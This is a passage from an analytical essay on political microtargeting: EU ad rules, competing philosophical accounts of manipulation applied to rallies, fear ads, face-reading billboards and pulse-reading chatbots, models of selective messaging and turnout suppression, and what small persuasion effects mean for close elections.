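Who Targets Me supports these transparency rules but objects to the added limits on targeting, which go beyond the GDPR. It thinks the platforms would probably have stayed without those limits. A case involving the Commission itself offers some support to both sides. In September 2023 the Commission ran ads on X, formerly Twitter, that used data about people's political views. The EU's data protection supervisor ruled this illegal and issued a reprimand, as Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024) reports. Existing privacy law was evidently enough to condemn the practice, but the ruling came 15 months after the two-week campaign started, which would be too late to protect voters in an election.

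The evidence on persuasion is relevant to both the benefits and the drawbacks of the law. If tailored ads are rarely much better than one good ad for everyone, parties lose little persuasive power when they have to stop tailoring. They lose far more when platforms refuse to carry any political ads. This especially affects local candidates, who have little use for an ad shown to a whole country.

Clearer rules on location would probably help more than dropping the consent requirement. Several participants at the EDPB's event praised guidance from Sweden's data protection authority on using approximate locations for local campaigns. Similar guidance for the whole EU might lead some publishers to sell political ads again, though Who Targets Me doubts that Meta and Google would return even if the EU changed the law.

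## When emotional tailoring becomes manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but a campaign can wrong voters without breaking that law. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from both force and honest argument. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and so about whether sending a frightening ad to an anxious person is manipulative. Some harms to democracy can occur even if a campaign manipulates no individual voter.

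### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion offers you reasons you can weigh, and coercion leaves you only one acceptable option, but in both cases you know what is happening. A manipulator steers your decision without your understanding how. The paper gives the example of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If his friends openly parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him without manipulating him, because he can take their aim into account. If they instead post articles about alcohol and weight gain, knowing he will see them and hiding their purpose, they manipulate him, even though the articles lead him to a choice he himself thinks better.

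Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a particular fear, and Susser and colleagues are more concerned the more closely the influence targets one person. But they treat only secrecy as strictly necessary for manipulation. Influence is not secret if people know roughly who is trying to influence them and how, even if they do not know every psychological mechanism at work. Smokers understand that a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is there to put them off smoking. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the picture so that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden.

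In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Without the word "sufficiently", a friend who recommended a film in a cheerful voice might count as a manipulator. Susser and colleagues object that the word brings in a moral judgement. They argue that if police are right to trick a kidnapper, then the police engaged his reflection as much as they ought to have, so the trick would not count as manipulation under Sunstein's definition. Sunstein's paper already contains an answer, which is that "sufficiently" concerns how much reflection takes place, not whether the influence is justified, but this leaves open how much reflection is enough.

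Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. In Susser and colleagues' summary, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things a person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues against it. An ad that made people more afraid than the danger warranted could manipulate them even if they all knew the campaign wanted to frighten them.

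Whether an appeal is manipulative can depend on whose ideal it is judged against. Noggle uses the manipulator's own view of what the other person should believe, want or feel. By that standard, a politician who sincerely but wrongly thinks migrants are dangerous isn't manipulating the voters he frightens, but one who gives the same speech knowing better is. The philosopher Anne Barnhill prefers an objective standard, which could cover the sincere politician too. But someone would then have to judge how much fear an issue deserves, and parties often disagree about that.

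The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people often notice when they are being manipulated. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative even when the target is aware of them. The 1964 "Daisy Girl" ad is a standard example of political manipulation, yet he finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip has either faced irresistible pressure or acted on a bad reason. In a shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that such cases may be failed attempts to hide the influence. Their position is consistent, but it means that openly terrifying voters with exaggerations could be wrong without being manipulation.

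### Emotions that inform voters

None of these writers objects to emotion as such. Susser and colleagues say that people who decide for themselves do so partly on the basis of their emotions. Sunstein accepts that emotions may themselves be judgements of value. On that view, fearing a flood is partly judging that it threatens something you care about, so a voter who feels nothing when she hears that her street is likely to flood may not have understood what the news means for her.

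An emotional appeal can convey something that a list of facts leaves out. Sunstein gives the example of a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples. The description is moving, but it is also relevant because the law is partly about those lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) similarly suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if that person plans to do something seriously immoral.

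It is less certain whether fear makes voters better informed. Fear helped Brader's viewers remember related news, but it can also lead people to look only at information from their own side.

True statements can also cause disproportionate fear. Sunstein imagines officials who warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour, when it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He considers this at least mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. A candidate could do the same by saying only that attacks in a city had tripled, when they had risen from one to three. Giving both numbers would let voters decide how worried to be.

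An emotion can be a reasonable response to a danger without being a reason to vote for or against anyone. Nuclear war was worth fearing in 1964, but that fear was a reason to reject Barry Goldwater only if he was more likely than Lyndon Johnson to start one. The "Daisy Girl" ad implied this without arguing for it. A fair test of a fear appeal has to consider both the size of the threat and the candidate's connection to it.

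Some emotional responses may not need reflection. Sunstein concedes that certain judgements are properly immediate, such as being attracted to a person or a food. He credits Barnhill with raising the difficulty this causes for his definition of manipulation, which she discusses in a published reply (Barnhill, 2016). Hope at a rally may be a response of this kind. If so, a speaker who arouses it without prompting much thought has not necessarily done anything wrong, and Sunstein's definition does not fully explain cases where a speaker abuses it.

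A weaker defence of emotional tailoring is that every message arouses some feeling, so campaigns may as well choose which. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle changes in how choices are presented, by arguing that the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make every deliberate influence acceptable. For example, passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

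### Four examples

The table applies the accounts to four kinds of emotional persuasion. The billboard here uses people's faces to choose which ad to show them.

| Example | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally speech that arouses hope | No, because the speaker's aim is obvious | Usually not, if the speech also gives reasons | Only if the hope is unwarranted |
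| Fear ad sent to people profiled as anxious | Yes, if they don't know why they got it | Depends on the ad | Only if the fear is excessive |
| Billboard that secretly reads faces | Yes | Depends on the ad | Depends on the ad |
| Chatbot that adapts to hidden body signals | Yes | Unclear, because it also gives arguments | Only if it creates false beliefs or unwarranted feelings |

The rally speech is the least troubling, even if the campaign used software to choose its tone, because listeners expect politicians to pick their words for effect. Sunstein also gives weight to roles. Voters know that campaigns want their votes, so they can be on their guard, although this does not mean they consent to every tactic. The speech becomes manipulative by Noggle's standard if the candidate promises a recovery that she knows she can't deliver.

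The accounts differ most clearly on the fear ad. Suppose two people receive the same accurate warning that a party's budget would cut flood defences. One gets it because she lives beside a river, and the other because software has classed him as anxious. Noggle's account gives no reason to treat them differently if flooding threatens both and the warning makes neither of them unreasonably afraid. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the campaign manipulates only the second, because he has no idea why he received the ad, while she could easily guess. Sunstein would look at the ad itself. He thinks frightening music and ugly photographs of an opponent can insult voters by steering them through associations. That objection would apply whether or not the campaign had profiled anyone.

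Susser and colleagues conclude that Cambridge Analytica's practices were manipulative because the company aimed to exploit individual weaknesses and people had little chance of knowing how it had tailored the ads. They assume that the company did what it advertised, but the evidence that it used personality profiles to choose ads is not strong enough to take this for granted. Their conclusion is therefore better supported as a judgement of the service the company sold than of the ads voters saw.

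The billboard's camera changes who sees which ad and why, but not the ads themselves. Someone who judges only the message will therefore find nothing new to object to, while for Susser and colleagues the whole problem is that the ads are selected secretly. They expect such cases to become more common as connected sensors spread through public places. The real billboard in Mexico City only recorded people's reactions, so it may have invaded their privacy, but it did not use their faces to influence them.

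The chatbot is harder to classify. Its use of people's heart rates is hidden, but it also makes arguments, which people have time to answer. Susser and colleagues' definition requires that people roughly understand the influence, so telling them that a sensor exists may not be enough. A campaign would probably have to say something like "we use your pulse to judge when you are upset, and then we soften our tone".

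In the chapter *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein revises his definition in a way that would make his verdicts on the billboard and the chatbot stricter. He now describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and adds that covert influence also fails to respect that capacity. Under this definition, a campaign that secretly monitored someone's body could count as manipulation even if the person thought hard about every argument.

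Susser and colleagues judge manipulation by secrecy, Noggle by unwarranted beliefs or feelings, and Sunstein by the loss of reflection. Exploiting a vulnerability makes matters worse, but none of them considers it enough by itself. Campaigns can check whether they could explain the tailoring to the voter without spoiling its effect. Sunstein says that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. Voters are unlikely to feel betrayed if they learn that a message was chosen because they live by the river, but they might well if it was chosen because software rated them as easily scared. This check misses open exaggeration, so a campaign would also have to ask whether the facts warrant the emotion.

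Some manipulation may still be right. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Sunstein gives the example of a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Campaigns can't easily use this defence, because nearly all of them believe their own victory would be good for the country, and accepting that belief as a sufficient excuse would excuse every side.

### Harms that need no manipulated voter

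A campaign can be truthful with every voter and still mislead the electorate. Suppose a candidate plans to raise fuel tax and cut immigration. Of every 100 voters, 40 like the tax but would reject her over immigration, 40 feel the opposite way and 20 dislike both policies. If everyone hears the full plan, nobody votes for her. If she privately tells each of the two larger groups about only the policy it likes, she gets 80 votes without lying. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) describes a mathematical model by Titova with a similar result, in which a candidate uses verifiable private messages to attract left-wing and right-wing voters at once and wins an election that she could not have won with public messages.

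A rival could undo this by telling each group what the candidate left out. Eldar and Hidir also describe a model by Schipper and Woo in which both candidates can target voters. In that model, voters learn everything about the candidates' positions, because for each voter one of the two candidates gains by revealing them. This result is reassuring where rivals have similar data and money, but less so when only one side can afford to target. Both models also assume that candidates know each voter's preferences perfectly.

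A campaign can publicize a policy its opponent left out without seeing the opponent's messages, but it has to see a false claim or an insinuation to answer it. Defenders of targeting can say that doorstep conversations have always been private, and that anyone who receives an ad can show it to a journalist. Public archives also let rivals look up ads. These defenses don't work well for chatbots, which can make a different argument to each person. Campaigns could publish their chatbots' instructions and let rivals question the chatbots, but this would reveal only what a chatbot tends to say.

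Campaigns can also gain by persuading the other side's voters to stay at home. Eldar and Hidir cite the 2010 "Do So!" campaign in Trinidad and Tobago, which criticised the political system itself and so discouraged young people from taking part. They attribute it to Cambridge Analytica, but the campaign predates that company, so its parent, SCL, presumably ran it. The consultants claimed to have reduced turnout among young Black people enough to swing the election, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. The campaign does not seem to have relied on fake news.

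Eldar and Hidir's own model suggests why discouragement can pay even without lies. In their example, a voter who leans towards candidate B has a 73 per cent chance of voting for him. Candidate A shows this voter some political content, which makes him think about what he wants. Four times out of five it confirms his preference, and his chance of voting for B rises to about 80 per cent. One time in five it gives him doubts, and his chance falls to about 40 per cent:

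0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72

On average, B loses about one percentage point of this voter's support, because doubt loses him more support than confirmation gains him. The result depends on how many people are close to not voting. Eldar and Hidir find that discouraging opponents is the better strategy under one published estimate of how burdensome people find voting. Making voting easier would not remove the temptation to discourage opponents, since in their model that strategy tends to work better when voting is less burdensome, while mobilising supporters tends to work better when it is more so.

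Someone who learns something true about a candidate and then stays at home has made an informed choice, which is a fair defence of honest criticism. It doesn't excuse a campaign that targets the other side's likely voters with the message that voting is pointless, while hoping its own supporters believe the opposite. Such a campaign can also reduce a whole group's influence. Black Americans made up a disproportionate share of the Trump campaign's 2016 "Deterrence" list. If the campaign had persuaded everyone on it not to vote, Black voters as a group would have lost political power even if each person had decided freely.

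Appeals to prejudice often do most harm to people who never see them. Noggle lists a leader's appeal to xenophobia among the usual examples of political manipulation, but immigrants would suffer from the resulting policies whether or not the voters had been tricked. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that American voters misjudge one another. Republicans thought that 32 per cent of Democrats identified as LGBTQ, when 6 per cent did, and Democrats thought that 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when 2 per cent did. Summerfield and colleagues warn that language models tend to produce caricatures unless people instruct them carefully. A campaign that aligned its messages to "the voters' bias", as Mohapatra and Mohapatra proposed, would have little reason to correct such errors.

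But starting from what people already believe does not have to strengthen their prejudices. In one experiment, an appeal to purity made conservatives more supportive of environmental laws. Summerfield and colleagues also note that researchers have questioned whether online "filter bubbles" make people more partisan, and that AI models trained to be balanced could show people a wider range of opinions. Tailoring reinforces prejudice when a campaign finds that useful, and a campaign can also reinforce prejudice by showing everyone the same ad.

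The last of these harms is that influence goes to those with money and data. Susser and colleagues worry that a few powerful companies control the tools of online manipulation. In experiments so far, however, personal data has added surprisingly little to persuasion, and cheap targeting may even help small parties that can't afford to advertise to everyone. The worry about platforms is harder to dismiss, because Meta and Google changed how every party in the EU could campaign when they stopped carrying political ads there.

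### Reaching neglected voters

The strongest argument for tailoring is that it can include people whom general campaigns ignore. Summerfield and colleagues say that messages tailored to voters' concerns may increase participation and raise interest in topics that matter to minorities. A national ad has to focus on issues that millions of people share, but a party can use tailored ads to explain its policy on sickle cell disease or island ferries to the people affected, in their own language.

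Whether campaigns will use tailoring this way depends on whose votes they want. A party has reason to contact a neglected group if it expects to win votes there, and reason to discourage the group from voting if it expects them to support an opponent. If it thinks the group won't vote, it may not spend money on them. None of this requires detecting emotions, because a campaign only needs to know which issues affect people.

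If targeted ads engaged people in politics, people should become more interested as they see more of these ads. Zarouali and Schreurs (2026) tested this in *From informed to overwhelmed* by surveying people three times around an election campaign. People who saw more targeted political ads were also more interested and involved in politics. But this could be because campaigns target people who are already interested, or because interested people spend more time where the ads appear.

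Zarouali and Schreurs therefore also compared each person with themselves over time. Suppose Anna usually sees ten targeted ads a week and Ben sees two. If Anna is more interested in politics, the ads may not be the reason. A better test is whether Ben's interest changes after a week in which he sees six. On this comparison, they found no significant effect on interest or involvement. The estimates leaned towards a harmful effect, as one would expect if a sudden increase in ads overwhelmed people, but could easily be due to chance.

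These results count against strong claims on either side, since they provide no evidence that targeting draws people into politics and no reliable evidence that it drives them away. They concern targeted ads in general, so an ad on a neglected issue might still have engaged people affected by that issue, and a discouraging ad might have put others off.

### Whether small effects make tailoring harmless

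Campaigns could defend emotional tailoring by arguing that a tailored ad is barely more persuasive than a good ad shown to everyone, so the practice may not seem worth worrying about. This argument has some force against claims that tailoring can control elections, but it is weaker when elections are close, because even a small gain could change the result.

In the hypothetical electorate described earlier, matching ads to personality gained 0.4 percentage points if the campaign knew each voter's true personality, and 0.08 points if it guessed from page likes. Suppose a campaign reaches 500,000 voters and, without tailoring, is equally likely to get any result from losing by 100,000 votes to winning by 100,000.

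| Matching effect (points) | Votes gained | Elections in which tailoring turns defeat into victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 400 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 1 in 100 |

A consultancy that achieved the larger effect in 100 such elections would change the winner in about one of them, and nobody would be able to tell which. If both sides tailored equally well, most of the gain would cancel out. The calculation shows that a small average effect can have a large consequence, but it doesn't show that tailoring is wrong, since an extra rally could also decide a close race.

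Repetition could also make the effect larger if campaigns show people new ads before the effect of earlier ones fades. About 40 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of matching faded at the same rate and each matched ad added 0.4 points, the total effect of showing people one ad a month would level off at 0.4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.7 points. With one ad a week, about 80 per cent of the effect would remain when the next ad arrived, and the total would approach 0.4 / (1 − 0.8), or 2 points. Both calculations assume that later ads work as well as the first, which is unlikely, so the weekly figure is probably much too high.

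A tailored ad can be wrong even if it changes no votes, just as a politician who offers an official a bribe does wrong even if the official refuses it. Susser and colleagues compare lying with deceiving. A person lies when she says something she knows to be false, but she deceives someone only if he believes her. Similarly, a campaign can use a manipulative practice without manipulating anyone. Critics can therefore judge the campaign by what it tried to do, which is easier to establish than what moved a particular voter.

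Susser and colleagues go further and say that a campaign can manipulate people who would have voted the same way anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. People care about making up their own minds as well as the result. If a campaign secretly frightened a loyal supporter into voting, she might object when she found out, even though she had always intended to vote for that party.

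How much small effects matter depends on why manipulation is wrong. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons. The first, which he associates with Immanuel Kant, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Even a failed attempt can do this. The second is that manipulation displaces the choices of people whose own lives are at stake, which is likely to make them worse off. An attempt that doesn't change anyone's choice does little of this harm.

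Small effects are a better argument against new laws than for excusing the campaigns. Sunstein thinks manipulation is so common, and often so trivial, that the burdens of regulating it would generally outweigh the benefits. A legislature could reasonably decide not to police every frightening ad. But small effects don't excuse a campaign manager who seeks out voters who scare easily, because if the method barely works, the campaign would lose almost nothing by not using it.
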